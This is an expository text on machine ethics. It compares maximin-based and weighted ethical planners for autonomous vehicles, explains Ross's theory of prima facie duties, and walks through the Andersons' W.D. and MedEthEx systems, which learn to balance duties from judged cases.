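Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of benchmark traffic situations. Some are recordings of real traffic in cities, in the country and on motorways, and others were invented to be dangerous. The researchers compared their ethical planner, which gave its principles equal weights, to a selfish planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks that each planner imposed on each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about the same risks as the selfish one, but exposed other people,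 especially pedestrians and cyclists, to clearly lower risks. The results for harm from collisions that actually occurred were less clear, with similar totals for other road users under both planners.

Geisslinger later repeated the test with weights taken from a public survey (0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin) and also ran each principle alone. The table gives the total harm from all simulated collisions. The other road users include pedestrians and cyclists.

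| Planner | Own car | Other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Maximin alone did almost as badly as ignoring risk altogether. It isn't designed to keep the total low, but of the five planners that took risk into account, it also did the most harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Some of the risks it imposed on others were above 0.3, higher than under Bayes or equality. The likely reason is that it allows a much more probable collision to make the worst possible one slightly milder. These results are strong evidence against a maximin that ignores probability. They are little evidence for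 or against Leben's version, because none of the six planners minimised the highest individual risk.

The mixture cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half compared with the selfish planner. Only part of that harm moved to the car's own occupants, who bore 0.51 more, while harm to other motorists rose by 1.07. The mixture differed very little from Bayes alone, causing slightly less harm to pedestrians and cyclists and slightly more to everyone else. Limiting the maximum acceptable risk to one in 100,000 made a bigger difference than any of these changes, reducing the mixture's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00.

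These figures are useful for comparing planners but not for predicting accidents. The simulated traffic follows fixed paths and never brakes for the car, so a vehicle behind may hit it when a human driver would have slowed down. For the same reason, the tests left out the responsibility term.

### A danger threshold for everyone else

*Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) limits maximin in a different way. Its planner applies ethical rules only when every available action leads to a collision. The Rawlsian rule starts from the action that spreads expected harm most equally, then reduces the largest expected harm as long as nobody else's rises. This can give a different result from maximin. Suppose the most equal action gives two people expected harms of 5 and 4.9, and another gives them 1 and 4.95. Maximin selects the second action, but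 the Rawlsian rule stays with the first because switching would raise the second person's expected harm by 0.05.

The researchers tested the Rawlsian rule in a simulation where two pedestrians step into the road and an oncoming vehicle blocks the other lane. They compared it with a utilitarian rule, which minimises total expected harm, and an egalitarian rule, which also penalises unequal harms. The car hit the first pedestrian under all three, at 4 metres per second under the Rawlsian rule, 3.1 under the utilitarian and 4.5 under the egalitarian. So the worst-off person fared better under the utilitarian rule than under the Rawlsian one. One scenario can't establish much, especially as the harm measure treated pedestrians and car occupants as equally fragile at these low speeds.

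Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, replaced the equal starting point with a danger threshold. The car minimises the largest expected harm, as long as everyone else's expected harm stays below the threshold. It must also obey the traffic code and not endanger people who had no part in the situation, so it may never drive onto the pavement.

The threshold changes the answer in the collision case over which Leben and his critics disagree. Suppose expected harm is each person's chance of dying and the threshold is 0.2. Braking gives four pedestrians a 0.95 chance of dying. The rule would accept this for one of them, but the other three are also above the threshold. Swerving gives the passenger a 0.99 chance and everyone else 0.01. Only swerving is permissible, so the car saves the four. The rule thus avoids the objection that maximin ignores numbers,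 but only when the choice is between endangering one person and endangering several. If swerving endangered two people just as gravely, both manoeuvres would break the threshold.

In that event, the car falls back on "ethical valences", weights that make some people's claims to safety stronger than others'. These can depend on the type of road user, age group or gender. Using age or gender is awkward because European Union legislation from 2022 forbids automated cars to weigh human lives by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. Evans and colleagues would like to base the threshold on the probability of severe injury, but the detailed crash data this requires are mostly privately held.

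### Maximin as a reward in training

A planner can also learn from maximin in training instead of calculating it while driving. Qian, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. They based its reward on Rawls's maximin principle, gave it images from the car's front camera, and had it replay accidents more often than uneventful driving. In the driving simulator CARLA, its decisions were more stable and easier to interpret than those of an ordinary deep Q-network. Most respondents to the researchers' survey accepted its decision.

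The survey supports the decision more than it supports maximin, since people can accept a manoeuvre that several principles would recommend. Training also makes it less clear what maximin requires, because a Q-network maximises expected reward, averaging over the possible outcomes. Suppose a manoeuvre will kill one of two people, with equal probability. If the reward is the payoff of whoever fares worst in each outcome, the manoeuvre scores 0, because someone always dies. Leben's algorithm would compare the two people's chances of survival and score it 0.5. A designer must choose between these two readings of "worst-off" before training, and it is hard to tell from the finished network which one it learned.

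### Successors and road tests

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich planner's ethical costs in a reinforcement learning system. The system maximises ordinary driving performance while keeping the expected total of ethical costs within a set limit, rather than adding them to the costs of delay and discomfort. During training, a multiplier increases the weight on ethical risk whenever the total exceeds the limit. On recorded traffic with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, the system reduced ethical risk compared with the baselines and still drove well. However, it predicted the movements of pedestrians and cyclists using the paths they actually took, with some random noise added, and no real car would have that information.

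*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner from Eindhoven that does not use maximin. The researchers criticise the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the car's own point of view. A driver with the car in her blind spot, for example, knows much less about what it will do than the car knows about her. Their planner estimates the risk from each road user's perspective and minimises a balance of the car's risk and everyone else's. In 683 simulated scenarios, the car's own risk was 7.5% to 8.7% higher than with a version that minimised only that risk, while the risk to each other road user was 8.4% to 22.3% lower. A version that considered only other people's risk produced the highest risk overall. The criticism of the Munich planner is fair about uncertainty but overstated about harm, since the Munich model separately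 estimates how badly each party would be hurt.

These results all come from simulation or recorded traffic. TUM announced that it would test its software on the street with a research vehicle called EDGAR, but the dissertation, accepted in 2024, still contains no test on a real vehicle.

### What is left of Rawls

Once maximin has a weight, other considerations can outweigh the worst-off person's claim. Rawls argues for a guarantee that nobody would trade away, so his argument cannot support a weight of 0.35. If the argument succeeds, the weight should be so high that nothing else matters until the worst-off are as well placed as possible, and if it fails, it gives no reason to choose any particular weight.

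Buchak's view that the worse-off deserve extra but limited weight could give some support to a mixture. It would justify counting the highest individual risk more heavily than the rest, but not adding a separate term that ignores probability.

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, by Kirchmair and Paulo, replies to the Munich planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, it objects that some of the principles have been taken out of context and may directly oppose each other. Opposition alone is a minor problem, because the weights exist to settle it. The objection about context is more serious for maximin, because Rawls applied it only to a society's basic institutions and gave equal liberties priority over it.

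Geisslinger also uses Rawls's veil of ignorance as a method for setting the weights. Participants in an online survey judged risks to two strangers without being involved themselves. But people behind Rawls's veil have a stake, since they will have to live with the result, and they must all agree. The survey's participants disagreed widely, and Geisslinger acknowledges that averaging their answers produces a compromise rather than a consensus.

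### Who should set the weights

The survey asked nine questions, each a choice between two options. In one, the first option gives one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other person unhurt. The second gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of a harm of 1, the greatest possible. The total risk is 0.48 either way, so the Bayes principle ranks them equally, while maximin favours the first option and equality the second.

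After excluding people who clicked through too fast, Geisslinger had 247 participants, mostly German and mostly men in their twenties. Their average weights were 53.5% for Bayes, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality, but the weight on maximin varied by about 85 percentage points between participants. For 80.6% of participants, some combination of the three principles reproduced all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. The model therefore fits most participants' choices, even though those choices differed. The weights do not transfer exactly to the planner, because the questions compared harms directly, without the exponent γ.

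Other studies also suggest that people would not choose pure maximin. Krügel's *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024) found in two projects that people care about both the probability and the severity of a collision. Krügel takes this as evidence against cars that only try to avoid collisions, and it is equally good evidence against a maximin term that leaves out probability. The Moral Machine experiment, which collected almost 40 million judgements, found a strong preference for saving more people over fewer.

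People disagree about whether such preferences should guide a car's software. Critics whom Krügel reviews point out that majorities can hold racist preferences, that surveys record choices without testing the reasons for them, and that most respondents have little experience of self-driving cars. Krügel answers that the people who bear the risks of traffic should have a say in how those risks are distributed. That is a good reason to consult the public, but a weak one for adopting their average preference.

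Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus among all road users, but they also call user choice an important requirement. Letting passengers choose seems risky, because Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had found that people approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians but would rather not buy one. The Munich weights limit this risk, because a passenger cannot use any of them to put her own safety first. In the simulations, a passenger choosing among the three principles to protect herself would have picked Bayes, which also produced the least harm overall.

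Designers' choices, such as the exponent and whether maximin applies to harm or to risk, can matter more than the weights, and they are hard to put in a survey. Showing people the consequences would help. Geisslinger's participants chose between pairs of imaginary people without knowing that a car driving by maximin alone would cause nearly twice as much harm as one minimising average risk. Some who favoured maximin to protect the worst-off might have answered differently if they had known.

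## Ross's theory of prima facie duties

Maximin compares people by how they will fare, so it ignores what has already happened between them. A care robot that followed it would treat bringing a patient the cup of tea it had promised her the same as bringing the tea to someone else who would enjoy it just as much. According to W. D. Ross, the promise gives the patient a claim that the other person lacks. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross points out that someone who keeps a promise is usually thinking about having made it, not about whether keeping it will have the best results. He revised the theory in lectures at Aberdeen in 1935 and 1936, published in 1939 as *Foundations of Ethics*.

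Ross thought two simpler theories got conflicts between duties wrong. Immanuel Kant held that duties such as telling the truth allow no exceptions, so it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, including knowledge and virtue as well as pleasure. Moore's theory, which Ross called ideal utilitarianism, settles every conflict, but it treats other people only as possible beneficiaries. They may also be one's friends, children or creditors, or people one has made a promise to, and in Ross's view each of these relations creates its own duty.

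### Real reasons and apparent ones

A prima facie duty is an act of some morally significant kind, such as keeping a promise, that would be the agent's actual duty if it were not also of another morally significant kind. The actual duty depends on all those kinds together. Breaking a promise in order to relieve someone's distress tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise and right because it relieves distress, but only the act as a whole is actually right or wrong. Ross compares this to physics, where gravity always tends to move a body in a certain direction but the body's actual movement depends on every force acting on it. Similarly, "promises ought to be kept" can hold without exception as a law about tendencies. The comparison is limited because Ross offered no rule for adding duties like the one physics has for adding forces.

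Ross apologised for the name "prima facie duty". A prima facie duty is not strictly a duty, since the agent may not be bound to act on it. "Prima facie", Latin for "at first sight", also suggests an appearance that might turn out to be an illusion, whereas Ross meant a real reason, which exists even when another reason outweighs it. Suppose a robot sees a man lying on the floor and starts to call for help, then finds that he is stretching. Its reason for calling was only apparent. If the man really has fallen, but a fire in the next room is more urgent, the robot still has a real reason to help him.

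In the lecture *Theories about the Ground of Rightness*, Ross complained that the phrase "prima facie duty" conveys both too much and too little. He accepted "responsibility" as a better word, but the old name stuck. The philosopher David Phillips, in *What Are Prima Facie Duties?*, argues that Ross lacked the modern concept of a normative reason (a fact that counts for or against doing something), but that his theory works better when restated with it.

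### The promise and the accident

In Ross's main example, someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but can help the victims of an accident only by missing the appointment.

| Act | Prima facie right because it | Prima facie wrong because it |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the friend | Keeps a promise | Leaves the victims without help |
| Help the victims | Relieves distress | Breaks a promise |

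Ross holds that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, which here is helping the victims. A utilitarian would agree, but because helping does more good. Ross's reason is that relieving distress is more of a duty in these circumstances.

The two explanations lead to different conclusions when the benefits are nearly equal. Suppose keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the person to whom it was made, breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else, and all the other consequences are equally good. Moore's theory requires breaking the promise for one extra unit of good. Ross thinks only a much greater difference would justify breaking it.

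In the lecture *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, Ross suggests treating a promised benefit as n times as binding as the same benefit without a promise, where n is always more than 1. An explicit, repeated or recent promise has a higher n than a casual one. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend but could help accident victims instead. If the meeting is worth 10 units to the friend and n is 5, breaking the promise is right only if it brings the victims more than 50 units, as first aid after a serious accident surely would. If keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it 1,001, any n above 1.001 is enough to justify keeping it. This is the nearest Ross came to a formula, but it covers only promises weighed against other benefits, and he doubted that anyone could give n a definite value.

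Ross concluded that duties do not really conflict, because prima facie duties can count for and against the same act, but only the act as a whole is obligatory or forbidden. This distinction avoids the contradiction a program would reach if it treated each obligation as a final verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) notes that if two acts tie for the best balance of prima facie rightness over wrongness, neither has the greatest, and it proposes requiring only an act whose balance is at least as good as any other's. If every option is more wrong than right, the agent presumably ought to choose the least wrong.

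*More Right than Wrong* argues that Ross never makes sense of how prima facie duties relate to the actual duty. It recommends dropping the separate idea of an actual duty and asking only what we have most duty to do. A robot would lose little from this change, since it has to rank its options anyway.

### Seven duties or five

Ross's first list has seven entries. Some of the examples below are his.

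| Duty | What it rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise, stated or implied | Returning a borrowed book as promised |
| Reparation | A wrong one has done | Paying for a window one broke carelessly |
| Gratitude | Help one has accepted | Helping a past benefactor before a stranger in equal need |
| Justice | Happiness out of proportion to merit | Stopping a cheat from taking an honest competitor's prize |
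| Beneficence | The chance to make others better off | Guiding a blind man across a busy street |
| Self-improvement | The chance to improve one's own character or mind | Learning to control a bad temper |
| Non-maleficence | The fact that an act would injure someone | Not stealing from one person to give alms to another |

Ross did not claim that the list was complete or final, and he soon shortened it. He argued that self-improvement and justice both come under a general duty to produce as much good as possible, so the Stanford entry counts five basic duties. Other obligations combine these duties. People should obey their country's laws partly out of gratitude for its benefits, partly because living there implies a promise to obey, and partly because the laws do good. Lying is wrong because it injures the person deceived and because entering a conversation implies a promise to be truthful.

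Ross's list has two gaps that matter for robots. It contains no duty to respect people's own choices, which are at stake when a patient refuses her medicine, and it barely covers equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Ross may need a duty of equity, because many people think a hospital short of intensive-care beds should give priority to the worst-off even when this does not produce the best outcome. Ross's theory would then also include concern for the worst-off person, but only as one consideration that others could outweigh.

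### Which duties weigh more

Ross held that non-maleficence is generally more binding than beneficence. We would not normally think it right to kill one person to keep another alive. The priority also applies when no life is at stake. Suppose one act gives Ann 10 units of pleasure and Ben 9 units of pain, while another gives Ann 1 unit of pleasure and hurts nobody. Both add 1 unit overall, so a utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain is indifferent between them. In Ross's view, the first act is wrong, because only a substantially greater benefit to one person can justify hurting another. Asimov's laws are strictly ranked, whereas Ross's priority allows a large enough benefit to outweigh a harm.

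Ross also gave a good deal of weight to keeping promises, repairing wrongs and returning services, but he thought no further general rules were possible. He never said how non-maleficence compares with these three. The Stanford entry reasonably supposes that he would have put it first, since it is normally wrong to injure a bystander in order to keep a promise.

Phillips would remove non-maleficence from the basic duties because of a well-known puzzle: if harming people is so bad, why may we not harm one person to stop someone else from harming two? He would treat harming as a special kind of evil that an agent should weigh along with other goods and evils. But a robot that followed this proposal could injure one bystander to prevent an attacker from injuring two, and few people would want to work beside such a robot.

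### Certain principles and uncertain verdicts

Ross thought people know the general duties in a quite different way from how they know the right answer in a particular case. He thought it self-evident, like an axiom of arithmetic, that a promise creates a prima facie duty, though this isn't obvious to everyone from childhood. A child sees that two matches and two matches make four, then that the same is true of balls on a wire, and eventually grasps that two and two always make four. Similarly, people first see that they ought, other things being equal, to keep particular promises, and later grasp the general principle.

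According to Ross, nobody has such certainty about the actual duty in a particular case, because an act usually has some features that make it prima facie right and others that make it prima facie wrong, and because nobody can trace its distant effects. Even if all the effects were known, no principle would let anyone deduce whether the act is right. He compares the judgement to deciding how beautiful a poem is, which nobody does by calculating from its separate merits and defects. People can form only what he calls "more or less probable opinions", though someone who reflects carefully is still more likely to do the right thing than someone who acts on a whim.

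Both halves of this view seem too strong. Ross wavered over whether justice was a separate duty, which is odd if the basic duties are self-evident. The Stanford entry points out that a lecturer who passes a drowning child on the way to meet a student can be as sure that she ought to save the child as she is of any general principle. In the lecture *The Knowledge of What Is Right*, Ross is nearly as confident about helping the blind man across the street. Designers can test a machine against such clear cases. Ross's account of learning resembles the way some machines learn from judged cases, but he thinks people learn from the cases only that promises count, not how much.

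Ross changed his mind about whether fulfilling a duty depends on success. In 1930 he held that someone who posts a promised book hasn't done her duty if the book never arrives. By 1939 he thought that people are obliged only to "set themselves" to bring about a result, so she has done her duty if she did her best. The later view suits a robot better, since its designers can check whether it acts sensibly on the information it has but can't guarantee the result.

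### What an overridden duty leaves behind

A decent person who misses an appointment with a friend to help accident victims feels what Ross calls compunction, which is milder than shame or repentance because she acted rightly. She also has a further duty to make it up to the friend. Philosophers call these after-effects moral residue. They are good evidence that the outweighed duty was real, because she would not owe the friend amends if she had never had a duty to keep the appointment.

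The source of the duty to make amends is less clear. Ross's duty of reparation rests on a previous wrongful act, but breaking this promise was right. Perhaps the duty of fidelity continues in whatever form the agent can still meet, so someone who could not come at three should at least explain and offer to come at five.

An overridden duty also differs from one that has lapsed. Ross discusses two sick musicians, one of whom has promised to put a new string on the other's violin before five o'clock. If the owner is plainly dying at a quarter to five, the promise no longer binds, because both men assumed that he would be well enough to play. His friend needn't make amends for not replacing the string. A care robot should therefore track whether an unfulfilled duty was overridden or has lapsed, and act accordingly, whether or not it can feel compunction. If it is late with a patient's promised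 cup of tea because another patient fell, it should apologise and still bring the tea, but if the patient who was promised the tea has gone home, it can drop the task.

### The complaint that the list is a heap

In 1931 the philosopher H. W. B. Joseph objected that our obligations are not "a heap of unrelated obligations". On this view, a good theory should explain what they have in common. Ross replied that fitting the facts matters more than neatness, and that nothing guarantees a single reason behind every duty. The objection would be weak coming from Moore, since his own theory had several basic goods and didn't explain what made them all good.

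This answers the objection fairly well for people. A program can also store five unrelated duties as easily as one, but a missing duty is a problem for a robot. Ross allowed that new circumstances might lead people to recognise a new duty, and a thoughtful person can notice that a situation matters in a way her principles don't cover. A robot with a fixed list would not detect the gap. A unifying principle might at least indicate where to look for the missing duty, so the lack of one is a greater handicap for a robot than for a person.

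### No rule for the final decision

Rawls called theories of this kind "half a conception", because they list principles without giving criteria for weighing them against one another. Ross argued that his opponents were no better off, since someone choosing between producing knowledge and producing pleasure also has to rely on an opinion about which is better. Maximin requires such opinions too once it covers more than one good, as Leben found when he had to compare an injury with a loss of liberty. According to the Stanford entry, Rawls's own tidy ordering also has a drawback, because it would forbid even a trivial violation of rights for the sake of an enormous benefit to the worst-off.

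The philosopher W. A. Pickard-Cambridge objected that ideal utilitarianism is easier to apply than Ross's theory. In *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, Ross's main reply is that a moral theory has to be true, and being easy to use is no evidence of that. He concedes that his theory is harder to apply in hard cases, where he has to evaluate the consequences, as a utilitarian does, and then weigh the promise as well. But in perhaps nine cases out of ten, he can see at once that he should keep his promise, while a utilitarian would have to check each time whether doing something else would be slightly better.

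That is a good reply for philosophers, but it is not much use to an engineer. Ross ends his account of the decision with Aristotle's remark that it "rests with perception". A person can rely on a trained sense of what matters, but a robot has only what its designers program into it or what it learns from data, so something must take the place of that judgement. The objection is therefore much more serious for machines, and the Andersons and others have tried to meet it by having programs learn from cases that ethicists have judged. Even without a full procedure, Ross's theory narrows the task by specifying which features a robot should look for.

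### Room to rationalise

Pickard-Cambridge also worried that people could use the theory dishonestly. Someone who breaks a promise for her own convenience can always say that the competing duty seemed weightier this time, even if she recently decided a similar case the other way. Critics cannot prove her inconsistent, because she never claimed to follow a constant rule.

Ross replied that his principles are consistent with one another because they describe only tendencies. It may be right to keep a promise if doing so slightly harms someone else, and wrong if the harm is greater. This is true, though it doesn't fully answer the charge, which concerns the weights of the duties. Ross can add that two acts alike in every morally relevant way must both be right or both be wrong. But no two real situations are exactly alike, so a person looking for an excuse will usually find a difference.

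A machine may do better than a person in this respect. Its designers can present it with the same case twice, or change only the names, and see whether the verdict changes. They can also fix its weights before anyone knows whom a particular decision will favour. But the people who supply the weights or judgements may themselves be biased. Ross took his data from the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people", and the Stanford entry reports the criticism that this makes the theory parochial. A manufacturer can install the same bias in every robot it sells, so that bias can affect more decisions than one person's would.

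### Whether maximising explains as much

A utilitarian might be able to explain everything Ross says about promises by counting their effects on trust, since keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in one another and breaking it weakens that trust. Suppose the gain and the loss are each worth 5 units. In the case of the 1,000 and 1,001 units, keeping the promise then produces 1,005 units and breaking it produces 996, so the utilitarian keeps it too. Ross answers by raising the benefit of breaking it to 1,011 units, before subtracting the loss of trust. The totals are then 1,005 and 1,006, and the utilitarian must again break the promise for a single unit.

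Pickard-Cambridge found cases that are awkward for Ross. In one, a rich miser pretends to be a pauper and obtains a promise of £100. Once the fraud comes out, hardly anyone would think the promise binding. Ross says that the promise rested on an implied agreement to tell the truth, which the miser broke. The Stanford entry replies that a utilitarian can explain this understanding of promises, since honouring fraudulent ones does no good. It also notes that a utilitarian would already count the considerations Ross uses to explain why some promises bind more strongly, such as the value of the promised service and how firmly the other person expects it.

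Ross's best example is a promise to a dying man. B promises to pass the man's property on to C, who knows nothing about it. After the man dies, B finds that D could put the property to better use. Nobody else will ever learn of the promise, so breaking it wouldn't weaken trust or disappoint anyone, yet most people would call giving the property to D an outrageous breach of faith. The example is a little awkward for Ross too, because elsewhere he says that keeping a promise brings some satisfaction to the person who received it, which is impossible here because that person is dead.

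A utilitarian can respond by counting a broken promise as bad in itself. The two theories then agree about B but still disagree about other cases. Suppose a care robot could break its promise to one patient so that two other robots could keep equally important promises to theirs. If the aim is to minimise broken promises, the robot should break its own. On Ross's view, the robot's promise gives it a duty to its own patient, and the other robots' promises do not give it the same duty.

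The objection is less troubling for a machine, because where the theories do agree, a designer has less reason than a philosopher to care which is correct and could use whichever is easier to program. But a program that only adds up good and bad results keeps no record of whom its choice let down. A designer who wants the robot to apologise to the patient and bring the late cup of tea would have to store that information separately.

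## Machines that learn to weigh duties from cases

Ross left the final weighing of duties to the judgement of a thoughtful person. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson wanted a machine to do the weighing, so they had computers learn how from cases on which ethicists agree. Like Pickard-Cambridge, they worried that people would otherwise use the theory to rationalise their choices. From the mid-2000s they built a series of systems, starting with a program that added up Ross's duties and leading to a robot that chooses its next task in a care home.

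### A weighted sum of duties

The Andersons named their first attempt W.D., after Ross, and presented it together with JEREMY, their program for Bentham's theory. For each possible action, the user rates how far it satisfies or violates each of Ross's seven duties. W.D. multiplies each rating by a weight for that duty, adds up the products and selects the action with the highest total. It adjusts the weights as the user supplies the right answers to more cases.

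In Ross's example of the promise and the accident, suppose that meeting the friend scores +1 for fidelity and -2 for beneficence, while helping the victims scores -1 and +2. If fidelity has weight f and beneficence has weight b, meeting the friend totals f − 2b and helping totals 2b − f. If a user answers that helping is right, f must be less than 2b. Each further answer adds a similar condition, and the method works only if some set of weights meets them all.

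### The medical adviser MedEthEx

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *MedEthEx*, turned from general ethics to medicine. Their program advises health workers on whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. An adviser was easier to start with than an autonomous machine, because the user supplies the facts, makes the final decision and deals with the cases on which ethicists disagree. The team chose medicine partly because they thought its ethicists agreed more often than those in other fields.

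The duties come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard work by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. It uses Ross's beneficence, non-maleficence and justice and adds respect for autonomy, one of the duties missing from his list. Justice plays no part in this dilemma, so only the other three duties apply. Anderson and colleagues call a refusal fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of both outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear.

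Each action then receives a value for each duty.

| Value | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Prevents severe harm | Greatly improves quality of life | Follows a fully autonomous wish |
| +1 | Prevents some harm | Somewhat improves it | Follows a wish that is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | Neither causes nor prevents harm | Neither action improves it | Not used |
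| -1 | Allows some preventable harm | Forgoes some improvement | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
| -2 | Allows severe preventable harm | Forgoes a great improvement | Not used |

Autonomy never scores 0, because the patient's choice is always at stake, and never -2, because nobody forces the treatment on the patient. Users don't have to learn the scale, because they answer questions about the patient and MedEthEx converts the answers into duty values.

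The team trained the program on four cases. They took the right answers from the work of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from their own ethicist, whose views they considered typical of the profession. The values below are in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Right answer | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic on long-held religious grounds | 2, 2, -1 | -2, -2, 2 | Accept | -4, -4, 3 |
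| 2. A patient refuses relief from a passing virus because of false rumours about the drug | 0, 1, -1 | 0, -1, 1 | Accept | 0, -2, 2 |
| 3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he is healthy | 1, 1, -1 | -1, -1, 1 | Try again | 2, 2, -2 |
| 4. A patient refuses simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | 0, 2, -1 | 0, -2, 1 | Try again | 0, 4, -2 |

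For each duty, the differential is the right action's value minus the other action's value. In case 1, accepting the refusal scores 4 lower than trying again on both non-maleficence and beneficence, and 3 higher on autonomy. The refusal will probably kill the patient, but it is fully autonomous and concerns his own body, so the doctor should accept it. In case 2, the patient is misinformed, but the drug would do too little good to justify pressing him. In case 3, the chemotherapy would give the patient a few more months, relatively free of pain. In case 4, the surgery could transform the patient's life.

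### From four cases to a principle

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that is true of every positive example and of no negative one. Each judged case supplies one positive and one negative example. Case 1 shows that an action with the differential (-4, -4, 3) is preferable to its alternative, and therefore that one with (4, 4, -3) is not. The program begins with a rule so general that it makes every action preferable to every other, then tightens the rule until it excludes all the negative examples. If the tightened rule also excludes a positive example, the program adds another clause to cover it.

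The finished principle has four clauses, one for each case, and each clause sets a lower bound on each differential.

| Clause learned from | Non-maleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | -4 | -4 | 3 |
| Case 2 | -1 | -3 | -1 |
| Case 3 | 1 | -4 | -2 |
| Case 4 | -4 | 3 | -2 |

An action is preferable if its differentials meet all three bounds in any one row. A bound of -4 excludes nothing, because no differential can be lower. Each of the other bounds is just high enough to exclude a negative example. In the row for case 4, beneficence must be at least 3 because pressing the patient with the virus, which was wrong, had a beneficence differential of 2. Autonomy must be at least -2 because pressing the religious patient, which was also wrong, had an autonomy differential of -3.

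In words, the principle is that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any preventable harm or forgo a great improvement in the patient's life. The autonomy condition comes from that bound of -2, because challenging a refusal lowers autonomy by 2 points when the refusal is not fully autonomous and by 3 when it is.

The answer in the antibiotic case changes if the patient refuses because of a false rumour instead of his religion, a case that was not in the training set. Accepting his refusal then scores 1 for autonomy instead of 2, so the differential for trying again is (4, 4, -2). This meets every bound in the row for case 3, so the doctor should try again. The differential for accepting, (-4, -4, 2), fails at least one bound in every row.

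The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of harm, three levels of benefit, and a refusal that either is or is not fully autonomous. The answer is "accept" in all nine cases where the refusal is fully autonomous. The other nine fit in a small table.

| If the refusal is not fully autonomous | No preventable harm | Some harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement forgone | Accept | Try again | Try again |
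| Some improvement forgone | Accept | Try again | Try again |
| Great improvement forgone | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Anderson and colleagues stress that four training cases were enough to settle the other fourteen. This is not very surprising, because twelve of the fourteen follow from the training cases by common sense. For example, if a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should certainly accept one with less at stake. Only the two cases in which the treatment would prevent harm but bring no improvement required a real generalisation. In case 3, the treatment would have done both, and the program dropped the condition about improvement because its method favours rules that restrict as few duties as possible. A principle that kept this condition would have fitted the four training cases equally well.

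Anderson and colleagues say that the principle supports Ross's view that non-maleficence outweighs beneficence, since any harm justifies trying again, but a loss of benefit does so only if it is great. The four judgements alone don't establish this, because it also depends on how the program filled in those two cases.

### Rawls's method without maximin

The Andersons use reflective equilibrium, a procedure they took from Rawls, though not from his theory of justice. He first outlined it in 1951. They begin with cases on which ethicists agree, have the program extract a principle, test it on new cases and refine it where it gives the wrong answer. The clause from case 2 shows why refinement may be necessary. It covers many combinations of values that nobody had judged, and the program treats them as correct until someone enters a counterexample.

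MedEthEx carries out only part of Rawls's method, because it revises the principle but takes the judgements about cases as given. That makes it hard for the program to correct an error that ethicists share.

Tolmeijer and colleagues use a common distinction between top-down systems, which apply a theory, bottom-up systems, which learn from examples, and hybrids of the two. MedEthEx is a hybrid because it gets its list of duties from a theory and learns from cases how to balance them.

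### Why a weighted sum fails

W.D.'s method cannot reproduce the four judgements. Give non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy the weights n, b and a. The right action must have the higher total, so the weighted sum of the differentials must be above zero in every case:

- Case 1: −4n − 4b + 3a > 0, so 3a > 4(n + b).
- Case 2: −2b + 2a > 0, so a > b.
- Case 3: 2n + 2b − 2a > 0, so n + b > a.
- Case 4: 4b − 2a > 0, so 2b > a.

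By case 3, 4(n + b) is greater than 4a. Combined with case 1, this makes 3a greater than 4a, which is possible only if a is negative. A negative weight would mean that respecting a patient's autonomy counted against an action. It would also contradict case 4, because case 2 would then make b a negative number lower than a, and 2b would be lower still.

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, write that they had formally proved linear weights insufficient, and they give this as a reason for using inductive logic programming. The proof is sound for the values they chose, but it depends on the scale. A fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more than a doubtful one, although the ethicists treat the difference as decisive. If it scored 4 instead of 2, the autonomy differential in case 1 would be 5 and the weights 0.3, 0.8 and 1 would fit all four cases:

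| Case | Weighted differential |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 − 3.2 + 5 = 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 − 1.6 + 2 = 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 + 1.6 − 2 = 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 + 3.2 − 2 = 1.2 |

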